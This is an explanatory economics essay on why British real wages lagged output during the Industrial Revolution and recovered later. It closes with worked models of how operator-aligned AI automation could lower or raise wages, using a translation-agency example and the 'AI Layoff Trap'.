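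Bootmaking changed over several decades, and cheaper boots sold in larger numbers. According to Platypus Economics, a newsletter that covered the research, Vipond thinks the slow pace mattered because it let older workers finish their careers in the old trade. However, the censuses were taken every ten years, so they can miss shorter spells of unemployment, and they did not record wages. A count of handloom weavers, for example, would have shown no sign of trouble until 1831, long after their pay had collapsed.

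### Why spinning and weaving turned out differently

Spinning machines raised weavers' pay because weaving, the next step in making cloth, still needed people. Power looms did not raise pay for another large group of workers, because spinning, the job most closely tied to weaving, already relied on machines. Clothing was also a small part of household budgets, so cheaper cloth left families little extra to spend on things that other people made. The order of the inventions therefore mattered a great deal. Earlier in the eighteenth century, improvements to the handloom had increased the demand for yarn and created more work for spinners.

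The weaving boom helped the spinners themselves less. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* gives the usual account that many spinners moved into weaving. Some did, but handloom cotton weaving gained only 132,000 workers between 1788 and 1820. Even if all of them had been spinners, they would be less than a fifth of the 700,000 people in Schneider's estimate. Many spinners also lived far from Lancashire and had worked with wool or flax.

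Weavers prospered for only about two decades. Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo probably formed his early, optimistic view of machinery by watching that boom. By 1813, when factories were starting to install power looms, the boom had drawn so many people into weaving that about twice as many depended on the handloom as in 1788.

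## Why did wages lag behind output?

Economists and historians have offered at least five explanations: capital was scarce, the population was growing faster than ever before, war and tariffs made food expensive, machines took over old tasks before many new ones appeared, and workers had little bargaining power. In all five, wages lagged even though machines such as the spinning mule and the power loom did what their owners wanted.

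Wages also grew slowly because there was little growth to share. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity growth, the output growth not explained by extra labour, capital and land, was roughly 0.3–0.5% a year before 1830. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth of only 5% a decade even between 1810 and 1860. But slow productivity growth can't explain why wages grew more slowly than output per worker.

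### Scarce capital

Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. Output depends on labour, capital and land:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the capital stock, T is the area of farmland, and A measures how much each worker can do. When A rises by 10%, ten workers can do what eleven did before. Wages can't keep rising in the model unless A does, but A also represents the labour-displacing machinery that Marx wrote about, since a rise in A means the same output takes fewer people.

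Capital grows when investment exceeds wear and tear, which Allen puts at 2.4% of the stock each year. Investment comes only from the savings of people who own property:

I = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × Y

Capitalists save 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents. Workers are assumed to save nothing, because household budgets from the period indicate that on average they didn't. So if £100 moves from wages to profits, investment rises by about £20.

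Capital and labour are also poor substitutes in the model. Allen calculates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 for 1810 and gives two reasons for the low figure. Much investment went into housing and infrastructure for growing towns, and each new urban worker needed about the same amount. Most trades also had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, weavers in England, where wages were high, used much the same looms as weavers in India, where wages were low.

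To see the effect of a low elasticity, suppose that in a simplified economy without land, workers receive 70% of income and the owners of capital 30%, and a new technology makes every worker 5% more effective.

| | Output | Wage | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capital, elasticity of 0.2 | +3.4% | −2.9% | +18% |
| Same capital, elasticity of 1 | +3.5% | +3.5% | +3.5% |
| 5% more capital, any elasticity | +5% | +5% | no change |

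In the first row, the wage falls even though every worker can do more. There aren't enough houses, workshops and tools to go with the extra effective labour, so an additional worker adds less than before, and owners of capital can charge more for its use. In this kind of economy, technology that makes workers more productive lowers the wage whenever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is smaller than capital's share of income. Once capital has also grown by 5%, the wage fully catches up with output.

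A low elasticity raises labour's share when capital becomes cheap and plentiful. Here it does the opposite, because capital is what falls behind.

Allen thinks this happened in Britain. He estimates that A grew by 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1801, then 1.3% a year until 1830. Capital became scarce, the profit rate rose and wages stood still. The higher profits paid for more investment, which rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as effective labour, and wages could rise with output per worker.

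### How well Allen's model fits

Allen had too few data to estimate the model statistically, so he calibrated it. He set the shares of income going to labour, profits and land at 68%, 10% and 22% for 1770 and at 58%, 32% and 10% for 1860, and solved for the production function that would yield those shares. He then adjusted A until the model's output matched the historical figures.

The model should therefore be tested against wages and profits between 1770 and 1860, which Allen did not use to calibrate it, rather than against output. It reproduces the flat wages of the early nineteenth century, their later rise at about the right time, and the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840. It also follows the broad trends up to 1913, but less closely. Allen attributes the poorer fit to food imports, foreign investment and emigration.

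This is a good result for such a simple model, but the shares he used to calibrate it differ from those he published for the same years (56.5% and 44.4% for labour), although the fall is of similar size. He also lowered capitalists' savings rate by hand for the 1760s and 1770s to improve the fit. The model worked almost as well when he recalibrated it with Clark's more optimistic wage data. The explanation therefore depends less on one wage series, but a good fit isn't very strong evidence for it, since the model can be made to fit rather different histories.

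Allen then changed the inputs to see what had caused the pause. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't change. With no population growth, wages rose almost in step with output per worker and the pause disappeared, because savings no longer had to equip a growing workforce. In his account, the pause required both faster technical progress and a growing population. The population grew just as fast after 1860, but by then there was enough capital for wages to rise anyway.

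He concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because owners needed a larger share of income to finance the investment. That conclusion depends heavily on the savings equation. Capitalists in the model save about a fifth of their profits. If they had saved more, a smaller shift in income would have been enough to finance the investment. The model also has no foreign lenders and no government that could have taxed rents to build houses and sewers.

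Allen's model replaced an older idea from the economist W. Arthur Lewis, that a large surplus of farm workers holds industrial wages down until industry has absorbed them. Allen objects that Britain had no such surplus. Only 36% of its workforce was in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the poor countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were among the highest in the world.

### Population growth

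Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, asked how fast the English population could grow without pushing wages down. Their wage equation, leaving out random shocks, is

wage growth = c − β × population growth

where c is the growth in the demand for labour, which they loosely call technological progress, and β is the percentage by which wages fall when the population rises by 1%. Wages stay constant when the population grows at a rate of c/β.

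| | c | β | Growth rate that keeps wages constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1570–1760 | 1.28% | 3.18 | 0.4% a year |
| 1761–1850 | 1.65% | 1.11 | 1.5% a year |

Population growth peaked at 1.5% a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, almost exactly the rate at which wages stay constant in Crafts and Mills's model. The same growth would have been disastrous before 1760. When Crafts and Mills applied the later changes in births and deaths to the pre-1760 economy, the model put real earnings in 1840 at 12% of their 1780 level. They don't consider this realistic, since famine or emigration would have intervened first, but it explains why the historian Tony Wrigley could call slow wage growth in this period "a truly remarkable achievement".

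Another simulation kept the faster growth in labour demand but removed the changes in births and deaths that began around 1760. People had started to marry earlier and fewer stayed single, while vaccination and quarantine reduced deaths from smallpox and other epidemics. Without those changes, real earnings would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with actual growth of less than 0.2%. The rise in births mattered more than the fall in deaths. Removing only the rise in births increases earnings in 1840 by 61%, removing only the fall in deaths increases them by 21%, and removing both increases them by 93%.

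These figures are very uncertain. The standard errors on the two growth limits are 0.33 and 0.84 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no change in the limit. Most of the estimated increase comes from the fall in β, whose standard error after 1760 is twice the estimate. If β had stayed at 3.18, the limit would have risen only to about 0.5%.

The 93% figure also looks too high. Workers received about 59% of output in 1840 by Crafts's estimate, so nearly doubling their pay would have taken more than all output, unless output per worker had also been far higher or food far cheaper. In Allen's model, stopping population growth altogether raises wages by only 46% between 1780 and 1840. In both models, population growth held wages down, but the size of the effect differs.

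Population growth may not have been independent of industrialisation either. Crafts and Mills argue convincingly that death rates fell for reasons unrelated to industry, since towns made people less healthy. They are less sure about births. Some historians think new industrial jobs let couples marry earlier, while others credit child allowances under the Poor Law or changing customs. If the jobs were responsible, industrialisation helped create the extra workers who held down wages.

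### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices at the start of the nineteenth century. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. These high food prices lowered real wages without lowering money wages.

Prices account for much of the lag. In Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840, the product wage (pay relative to the price of what Britain produced) by 40%, and the real wage by 27%. About three-quarters of the gap between output and real wages arose because workers' cost of living rose relative to the price of British output. The remaining quarter reflects a fall in labour's share of income.

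War and bad weather explain only part of that price gap. The new machines also widened it by making exports cheaper. The worst food shortages were brief. In 1800, when grain prices spiked, real earnings were 28% lower than Crafts and Mills' model predicts, but by 1820 the difference was only 5%. The Corn Laws lasted longer and may have held wages down, but real wages rose by 11% between 1830 and 1840, while the laws were still in force, so their repeal didn't start the recovery.

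Allen suggests that the Corn Laws were incidental, because his model fits well without them. This isn't a fair test, because the model has only one good. Food therefore can't become more expensive relative to cloth, and any effect of food prices on wages has to show up as something else.

### Automation with few new tasks

Frey, like Acemoglu and Johnson, puts more weight on the kind of technology Britain adopted. Early machines mostly took over existing work. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks for people became central to industrialisation only with the railways of the 1830s, and widespread only after about 1850. If so, output per worker could rise without making an additional worker worth much more to an employer.

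The pay of workers in the expanding industries fits this account. Cotton factory workers had jobs that the machines created, yet their real wages fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and rose little before 1850. Coal miners earned the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800, although mining was growing quickly and using steam engines. However, rapid population growth could also have held wages down by giving employers plenty of people to choose from.

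It is also unclear how rare new tasks were, since Crafts sees "a proliferation of new tasks" in the growth of the lower middle class. The share of the workforce that automation affected is unclear too. Mechanised industry employed few people, but machines also displaced many outside it, such as hand spinners. Threshing machines took away the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who rioted against the machines in 1830–32.

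Between 1770 and 1840, farm wages did better in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, than in rural Dorset, which is evidence against machines being the main cause of low wages. Crafts and Mills find that real farm wages rose by 23% in Lancashire, even though its population grew by about 370%. In Dorset they fell by 25%, with population growth of only 80%. The figures are rough because there are no separate price indices for the two counties, and the comparison is limited because farm labourers didn't compete with power looms. Still, it suggests that industry as a whole raised the demand for labour nearby, even though it ruined the weavers.

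### Weak bargaining power

British law favored employers. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from acting together to raise their pay. No one enforced such a ban against employers, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit another employer in the area. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, so workers had little chance of changing these laws.

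Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that changes in labour demand affected how often employers prosecuted. *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced all of the 2013 paper's regression tables. Employers evidently used the law in response to the labour market, but a count of prosecutions doesn't show how much the law lowered wages.

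Acemoglu and Johnson consider workers' lack of votes and bargaining rights critical to why they missed out on the gains. Employers could keep more of the gains from a new machine if their workers had nowhere else to go. But workers had been just as powerless in the eighteenth century, when wages kept up with output better by Allen's figures. Their lack of rights can therefore explain why wages were low, but not why they started to lag. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that the move from home to factory itself changed the balance of power.

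The timing doesn't fit well either. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, though it restricted strikes again a year later. Real wages rose by only about 2% between 1820 and 1830, then by 30% between 1830 and 1850, when most workers still had no vote and could still go to prison for leaving a job. Weak bargaining power probably made the pause worse, especially in the factory towns, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

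### Which explanations depend on a falling labour share

Allen's explanation of the pause depends more than any other explanation on the fall in labour's share, because it attributes the pause to a shift of income from wages to profits. In his figures the profit rate doubles between 1800 and 1840, as his model predicts. But in Crafts's figures it barely moves over the same period, from 15.3% to 15.9%, and most of its overall rise comes before 1800, when technical progress was still slow.

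The account of investment has the same problem. With Allen's shares of income, his savings equation gives an increase in investment from 7.6% of output in 1800 to 9.3% in 1840. With Crafts's shares, it gives a slight fall, to 7.3%, although actual investment had reached about 11%. If Crafts is right, something other than a transfer from workers paid for Britain's new capital. Property owners may have saved more of their income.

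Automation and weak bargaining power both tend to reduce workers' share of income, so they too can explain why the average wage lagged only if that share fell. If it didn't, they can still explain the losses of weavers and hand spinners, but other workers must have gained enough to offset those losses in the national figures.

The explanations based on population growth and food prices don't require a fall in labour's share. They are linked, since more people on the same amount of farmland make food more expensive. Crafts's figures for 1800–1830 fit this pattern. Rent per acre rose by 1.6% a year and the product wage by 0.6%, while the profit rate fell slightly. Population growth is probably the best-supported explanation of the five, because it is consistent with both sides' figures and Allen's own model doesn't produce the pause without it.

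Population growth is also compatible with the scarce-capital explanation, as Allen's simulations show, and with the automation explanation, since displaced workers do worse when many others are looking for jobs. Scarce capital and automation are harder to reconcile with each other. In Allen's model, more capital raises wages by relieving a shortage, but if new capital mainly replaces workers, more of it can lower wages. High investment and the railways, which created new tasks, both arrived in the 1830s and 1840s, just as wages began to rise, so the national averages can't show which mattered more.

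## What brought sustained wage growth after the 1840s?

Faster investment and productivity growth are the best-supported explanation for why real wages began to rise in the 1830s. The main reforms that gave British workers more power came between 1867 and 1884, too late to have started the rise. They may still have helped later in the century, when wages grew faster than output per worker.

### Which changes came early enough

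In Crafts's figures, real wages rose by about 2% in the 1820s, 11% in the 1830s and 17% in the 1840s. Later developments can't have caused the faster growth that began in the 1830s, although they may have kept wages rising or spread the gains to more people.

| Change | Date | Early enough to start the rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages begin their sustained rise | 1830s | |
| Investment grows from 6% to 11% of output | 1760 to 1830s | Yes |
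| Railways | from the 1830s | Yes |
| Other new tasks become widespread | after about 1850 | No |
| First extension of voting rights | 1832 | Yes, but few workers gained a vote |
| Factory Acts | 1833 and 1847 | Only the first |
| Repeal of the Corn Laws | 1846 | No |
| Mass emigration | mostly after 1850 | No |
| Votes for many urban working men | 1867 | No |
| State schooling | 1870 | No |
| Cheap American grain | after 1870 | No |
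| Secure legal status for unions | 1871 and 1875 | No |
| End of criminal penalties for leaving a job | 1875 | No |
| Third extension of voting rights | 1884 | No |

A change that came before wages grew didn't necessarily cause the growth. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the 1832 Reform Act increased the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. The early Factory Acts mainly limited the hours of children and women in textile mills. Shorter hours reduce weekly pay unless hourly pay rises to compensate, and only a small part of the workforce worked in mills, so these acts probably didn't change the national average wage much.

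It is also uncertain when wages began to rise. If the rise began around 1820, as Humphries and Weisdorf's series suggests, even the railways came too late to start it.

### The case for investment and markets

Allen's growth figures show two changes in wages, one around 1830 and another around 1860. The figures below for capital per worker come from dividing its contribution to output growth by capital's assumed 35% share of income.

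| Growth per year | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.89% |
| Output per worker | 0.63% | 1.12% | 1.03% |
| Real wage | 0.00% | 0.86% | 1.61% |

After 1830, output per worker grew about half a percentage point a year faster than before. Half of that improvement came from extra capital per worker and half from higher productivity. Annual wage growth rose by 0.86 points, so faster output growth can explain a little over half of that increase. The rest came from wages no longer falling so far behind output, which Allen attributes to capital having caught up with technology.

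His model produces this recovery without unions, voting reforms or trade, which is good evidence that wages could have risen without reform. The strong wage growth of the 1830s and 1840s, before most workers had the vote, also supports this.

Railways probably helped in two ways. They raised investment in the 1840s above the level that Allen's model predicts from profits and rents, so the boom was more than capitalists reinvesting a fixed share of their profits. They also offered a new service that even the poor bought, whereas earlier inventions, as Allen (2021) points out in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, mostly made existing goods cheaper. Allen argues that without a steady supply of new products, people would soon have had all the manufactures they wanted, and demand would have stopped growing.

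### The end of the hand trades

In his 2021 work, Allen also offers a different explanation for the recovery. He argues that average wages stagnated because falling pay in the hand trades offset rising pay in the expanding trades. When machines ruined one hand trade, its workers moved into others and pushed down pay there too. The average could rise only once factories had replaced the hand trades altogether.

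Stocking knitting is his clearest example. Britain had almost 50,000 hand-operated knitting frames in 1844. The work was easy to learn, so men who had lost other jobs, such as handloom weaving, took it up, and by the 1840s most knitters were poor. Steam-powered knitting became practical after Matthew Townshend invented a new type of needle in 1847. As steam factories replaced the old frames, output per worker and wages rose. Collective bargaining developed in the 1860s, after the first successful factories opened.

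Part of this recovery is arithmetic. If a tenth of workers earn half as much as everyone else, and their trade disappears without anyone taking their place, the average wage rises by about 5% even though nobody has had a pay rise. Handloom weavers made up about a tenth of the male workforce in 1820, so their disappearance could have raised the average by a few per cent, but not by 30%. The larger effect must have been that they no longer held down other workers' pay.

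The gains often went to people other than those who lost their trades. At the start of the nineteenth century, women making lace by hand produced about five meshes a minute. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines could make 40,000 a minute, and the price of lace had fallen from 100 shillings a square yard to sixpence. The men who ran the machines had a union and earned high wages, while the women's trade disappeared.

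This account differs from Allen's 2009 model, which adapts the economist Robert Solow's standard model of growth. By 2021 Allen thought Solow's approach was a poor fit for the Industrial Revolution because it assumes that wages and output per worker rise together and that new technology comes from outside the economy. His 2009 model drops the first assumption but keeps the second. Both of his explanations rely on markets and technology, but in the 2009 model wages could not rise until Britain had enough capital to equip its workers, while in the later account they could not rise until the old way of working had died out.

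### Why wages outgrew output after 1860

In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 1.61% a year from 1860 to 1900, nearly twice as fast as in the previous thirty years, while growth in output per worker slowed slightly. Faster technical progress therefore can't explain the faster wage growth after 1860. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, describes productivity growth from the 1870s as slow.

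Allen attributes the later wage growth mainly to continued investment, and his model produces a rising labour share after 1860. But the model fits this period less well, and for the last few years its production function implies that adding capital would reduce output, which violates a standard assumption.

Cheap food is a strong rival explanation. American grain lowered the price of wheat in Britain after 1870, which raised real wages without costing employers anything. Allen thinks it was not decisive, but his model has only one good, so it is no better a test of cheap grain than of the Corn Laws.

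Cheap imports may also make the recovery in labour's share look larger than it was. Allen's use of the cost of living made the share look too low before 1840 and could make it look too high after 1870. If bread became cheaper and nothing else changed, his labour share would rise even though employers paid the same proportion of their income in wages. Crafts's corrected shares end in 1860, so they can't show how much of the later rise is real.

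Emigration probably raised wages too. Millions of people left Britain for North America and Australasia in the second half of the century, leaving fewer workers to compete for jobs than there would otherwise have been. But the population still grew as fast as it had before 1860, so emigration only kept growth from speeding up.

### The case for institutions: votes, taxes and schools

The case that political reform raised workers' incomes is strongest for these later decades, because the main reforms came just as wages began to outgrow output. The 1867 Reform Act expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. The 1884 act then doubled the electorate.

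Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich gave up power to avoid a revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally. The rich could respond by handing over some money, but everyone knows the payments would stop once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because a poor majority will set taxes from then on. Some historical evidence supports this. The prime minister, Earl Grey, defended the reform that became the 1832 Reform Act as a way to prevent revolution, and riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Reform Act.

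Their evidence that reform then reduced inequality rests mainly on timing. They cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.55 in 1881 and 0.443 in 1901. Inequality therefore peaked within a few years of the 1867 act.

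That fits well, but the evidence is a handful of dates and estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson themselves describe as not extremely reliable. It is also unclear how votes could have reduced inequality so quickly. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions arrived only between 1906 and 1914, long after inequality had started to fall.

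Schooling was also slow to take effect. Parliament committed the government to universal education in 1870, when only 40% of ten-year-olds were in school. The figure reached 100% by 1900. But a ten-year-old in 1870 was only 21 in 1881, by which time about two-fifths of the fall in the Gini coefficient had happened. Most of the workforce had grown up before 1870. Better schooling may have raised wages near the end of the century, but it can't explain much of what happened in the 1870s.

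Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues later found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality and doesn't reduce it everywhere. This makes it harder to assume that wider voting rights alone brought sustained wage growth in Britain.

### Prison for leaving a job

The best causal evidence on institutions concerns the law that made it a crime for workers to break an employment contract. Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, an earlier version of their 2013 article, show that employers in England and Wales brought more than 10,000 prosecutions a year under this law between 1858 and 1875, usually against workers who had left before their contracts ended. Under an 1823 act, courts could sentence such workers to three months of hard labour. An 1867 reform replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but workers who couldn't pay, or who refused to return to their employer,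 could still go to jail.

Voting rights helped end this system. Unions campaigned against it, and to win over newly enfranchised workers, candidates in the 1874 election promised to abolish the penalties. A Conservative government abolished them in 1875, against the wishes of many employers who supported the party.

Naidu and Yuchtman tested whether this raised pay by comparing wages in 52 English and Welsh counties from 1851 to 1905. If the law had held wages down, pay should have risen most after 1875 in counties where employers had used it most. In simplified form, their regression is

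log(wage) = β × (after 1875) × log(earlier prosecutions per head) + county effect + year effect + controls

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes wage growth that all counties shared, so β measures the extra wage growth after 1875 in counties with more prosecutions.

They found that a county with one standard deviation more prosecutions, or about twice as many, had wages 1–1.5% higher after the law changed. When they also controlled for the previous year's wage, the first-year gain was only 0.2–0.4%. In those regressions, about 85% of any wage increase carries over to the next year, so the gain would eventually reach roughly 1.5–2.5%.

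High-prosecution counties did not have significantly higher wages in any five-year period before 1876, which supports the view that the change in the law caused the later difference. The wage data are a weakness, though, because Naidu and Yuchtman had yearly county wages only for builders and coal miners. They estimated the rest from national pay in each industry and the mix of jobs in each county, so counties with many prosecutions could seem to gain simply because their main industries did well. When they allowed coal, iron, textile and union areas to follow different paths after 1875, the estimated effect fell by half but remained statistically significant.

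Some of the wage gain after 1875 may also have come from stronger unions. An 1859 act permitted peaceful picketing. The Trade Union Act of 1871 and a further act in 1875 then removed most of the remaining legal threats to unions and strikes (Smith 2015, *Labour under the law*). Membership of the Durham Miners' Association grew from 1,899 in 1870 to 38,000 in 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman control for union strength only roughly, using membership of one engineering union. Pay tended to be higher where that union had more members, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the seven regressions that included its membership.

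The 2013 article's results later held up in 50% of the robustness checks run by Campbell and colleagues. Those checks concerned the finding that employers prosecuted more when labour was in demand, so they don't directly test the effect on wages. The 50% score is close to the mean of 51% that some of the same researchers found across 17 papers from the same journal, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025).

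The estimated effect is small. At Allen's average rate for 1860–1900, real wages would have grown by about 49% in the 25 years after 1875, so a gain of 1–2.5% amounts to less than two years of normal growth. But the estimate comes from comparing counties, and the year effects would absorb any rise in pay that abolishing the penalties or legalising unions brought to every county. The national effect could therefore be larger.

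Higher pay also didn't necessarily make these workers better off. Naidu and Yuchtman think many workers had accepted lower wages in return for the job security of long contracts, and that the threat of prosecution made those contracts possible. In one 1844 dispute, for example, coal owners offered miners monthly contracts, and the miners asked for six-month ones. After 1875, long contracts became rarer and wages higher but less stable. In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, workers are no better off after the change and may be worse off, although the model leaves out any benefit from stronger unions. Workers still had good reason to want the penalties gone, since employers could use them against people who organised or went on strike.

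### How long the recovery took

In Allen's figures, wages took about a century to catch up with output. The table compounds his growth rates from 1800.

| 1800 = 100 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 121 | 169 | 254 |
| Real wage | 100 | 100 | 129 | 245 |
| Wage relative to output | 100 | 83 | 77 | 96 |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before the average wage began to rise. Workers then grew richer, but for part of the next thirty years their wages rose more slowly than output. Labour's share of income regained its late eighteenth-century level only around 1900, then fell again in the decade before the First World War.

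In Crafts's figures, real wages fell clearly behind output only after 1820 and had nearly caught up by 1850. The delay was therefore about thirty years if Crafts is right and about a hundred if Allen is.

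## How could an AI that does what its operator wants lower wages?

An intent-aligned AI can lower wages as the power loom did, by giving employers a cheaper way to get what workers produce. Suppose a translation agency asks an AI system to cut the cost of its documents. The system writes good first drafts, flags passages that may be wrong and does nothing the agency would object to. The agency now needs a translator only to check each draft, so it buys half as many translator hours per document. As with the insurer's claims handlers earlier, pay can then fall even at agencies that have never used AI. It can also rise, if cheaper translation attracts enough new customers. Economists use the term "pecuniary externality" for a loss that reaches people through a market price.

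### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. Automation lowers the demand for labour through a displacement effect and raises it through a productivity effect. New tasks also raise it, which the paper calls the reinstatement effect.

The translation agency example shows how the first two effects compete. Suppose a city's agencies sell 1,000 documents a month. Each document takes an hour to draft and an hour to check, and translators earn £20 an hour. Competition keeps the price at cost, which is £40. The translators always work 2,000 hours a month in total, and a 1% cut in price raises demand by about 1.5%.

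AI then takes over the drafting. Translators can now check 2,000 documents in the same 2,000 hours, but customers will buy that many only if the price falls to £25.20 each. Each document needs one AI draft and one hour of checking, so a translator's hourly pay is £25.20 minus the cost of the draft.

| | Without AI | AI draft costs £10 | AI draft costs £2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per draft at the old wage | – | £10 | £18 |
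| Documents a month | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Price per document | £40 | £25.20 | £25.20 |
| Translators' hourly pay | £20 | £15.20 | £23.20 |
| Translators' share of the price | 100% | 60% | 92% |

Both systems take over the same work, but the £10 system cuts translators' pay by 24% and the £2 system raises it by 16%. Pay would stay the same at a cost of £5.20 a draft, about a quarter of what a translator used to charge. A system that is only somewhat cheaper than translators can therefore be worse for them than one that is far cheaper. Translators' share of the price falls in both cases, in line with Acemoglu and Restrepo's result that automation always reduces labour's share.

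The outcome also depends on how much more translation customers buy when the price falls. If a 1% price cut raised demand by 1% or less, translators' pay would not rise even if drafts were free.

New tasks can keep wages from falling even when AI cuts costs only slightly. Suppose the agencies use the £10 system, and clients start paying translators to adapt videos for foreign audiences. If this new work takes up a quarter of translators' hours, they check only 1,500 documents, the price settles at £30.53, and hourly pay rises to £20.53, slightly more than before AI.

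When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to US industries, they found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. They used these changes to explain why employment growth had slowed. Their data end before today's AI systems, so we can't tell from them how many new tasks AI will create.

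### Builders of AI, its competitors and everyone else

The translation example covers only one occupation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a whole economy with three kinds of workers. Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and customer service staff, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. The third group, which includes nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

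Once firms use both AI and substitutable workers for the same work, they will pay those workers no more than the price of the AI that could replace them. In the simplest version, only complementary workers build AI, and each makes A units of it, where one unit does the work of one substitutable worker. The price of AI is then the builder's wage divided by A, so

substitutable wage = builder's wage / A

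If AI becomes four times as productive, builders earn four times as much as the people they compete with. The next table shows what happens to each of the three groups when they are equally large and equally important in producing other goods. Firms start using AI when A reaches 1.

| Change since firms started using AI | A = 2 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | +4% | +16% |
| Wage of AI builders | +39% | +86% |
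| Wage of the third group | +4% | +16% |
| Wage of substitutable workers | −31% | −54% |

In the last column, the average wage rises by 16%, but a third of the workforce loses more than half its pay. Labour's share of income doesn't fall, because the model has no capital and all income goes to workers. National figures for wages and labour's share could therefore show no decline while one group gets much poorer, as handloom weavers did.

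In another version, substitutable workers can also help build AI. Their wages stop falling once AI has taken over all their old work, and then rise with output. But if AI can also replace them in building AI, this recovery never happens.

In this model, a worker who retrains to build AI earns the higher wage, but the wage gap between people who build AI and people who compete with it stays the same. More builders make AI cheaper, which lowers the wage of those who still compete with it. A very large change in the number of builders could move the economy into a different stage, where this result no longer holds.

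Taxes can make every group better off, because total output rises. In a version of the model with only builders and substitutable workers, in equal numbers, a 25% tax on builders is enough to keep the substitutable workers at their old wage when A = 4. At A = 9 the rate needed falls to 22%, because builders' pay has grown so much. Sharing the gains equally requires higher rates, which rise from 38% at A = 4 to 44% at A = 9. These taxes don't reduce output in the model because everyone works the same hours regardless of take-home pay, but real builders might work less or move abroad.

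Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls all AI production. It charges more and sells less than competing companies would, so workers whom AI can replace lose less pay, but output is lower. Taxing the company's profits can't fully compensate these workers at first, because their wages start to fall before the profits become large. In one simulation, the profits cover the loss only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it.

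### Why firms might automate more than suits them

In the examples so far, employers gain from automation, or at least don't lose. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms can automate so much that they hurt themselves as well as their workers. Workers are also customers, so each layoff takes some spending away from every firm in the market.

The model has N identical firms in one sector. Automating a job saves a firm s, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI, c. It also reduces spending on the sector's products by

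ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the sector and η is the share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a firm automates more. The number k measures how steeply it rises. If a firm automates a share α of its jobs and the average across all firms is ᾱ, its profit per job is

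profit = constant + sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²

All firms charge the same price and sell the same amount, so each bears an equal share of any fall in spending. A firm that automates one more job saves s but loses only ℓ/N in sales, because its competitors bear the rest. It keeps automating until the next job would add nothing to its own profit:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

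s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the excess automation:

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss, but the gap grows with the number of firms. Knowing about the problem doesn't help, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its competitors do.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage w, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay. The saving s is then 0.70w and the lost spending ℓ is 0.35w. With very many firms, each automates 0.70w/k of its jobs, twice the cooperative rate of 0.35w/k. The table sets k equal to w.

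| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Change in profit per job, as a share of the old wage | Change in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or all cooperating | 35% | +6.1% | −24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6% | −37% |
| 7 | 65% | +1.6% | −45.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | −49% |

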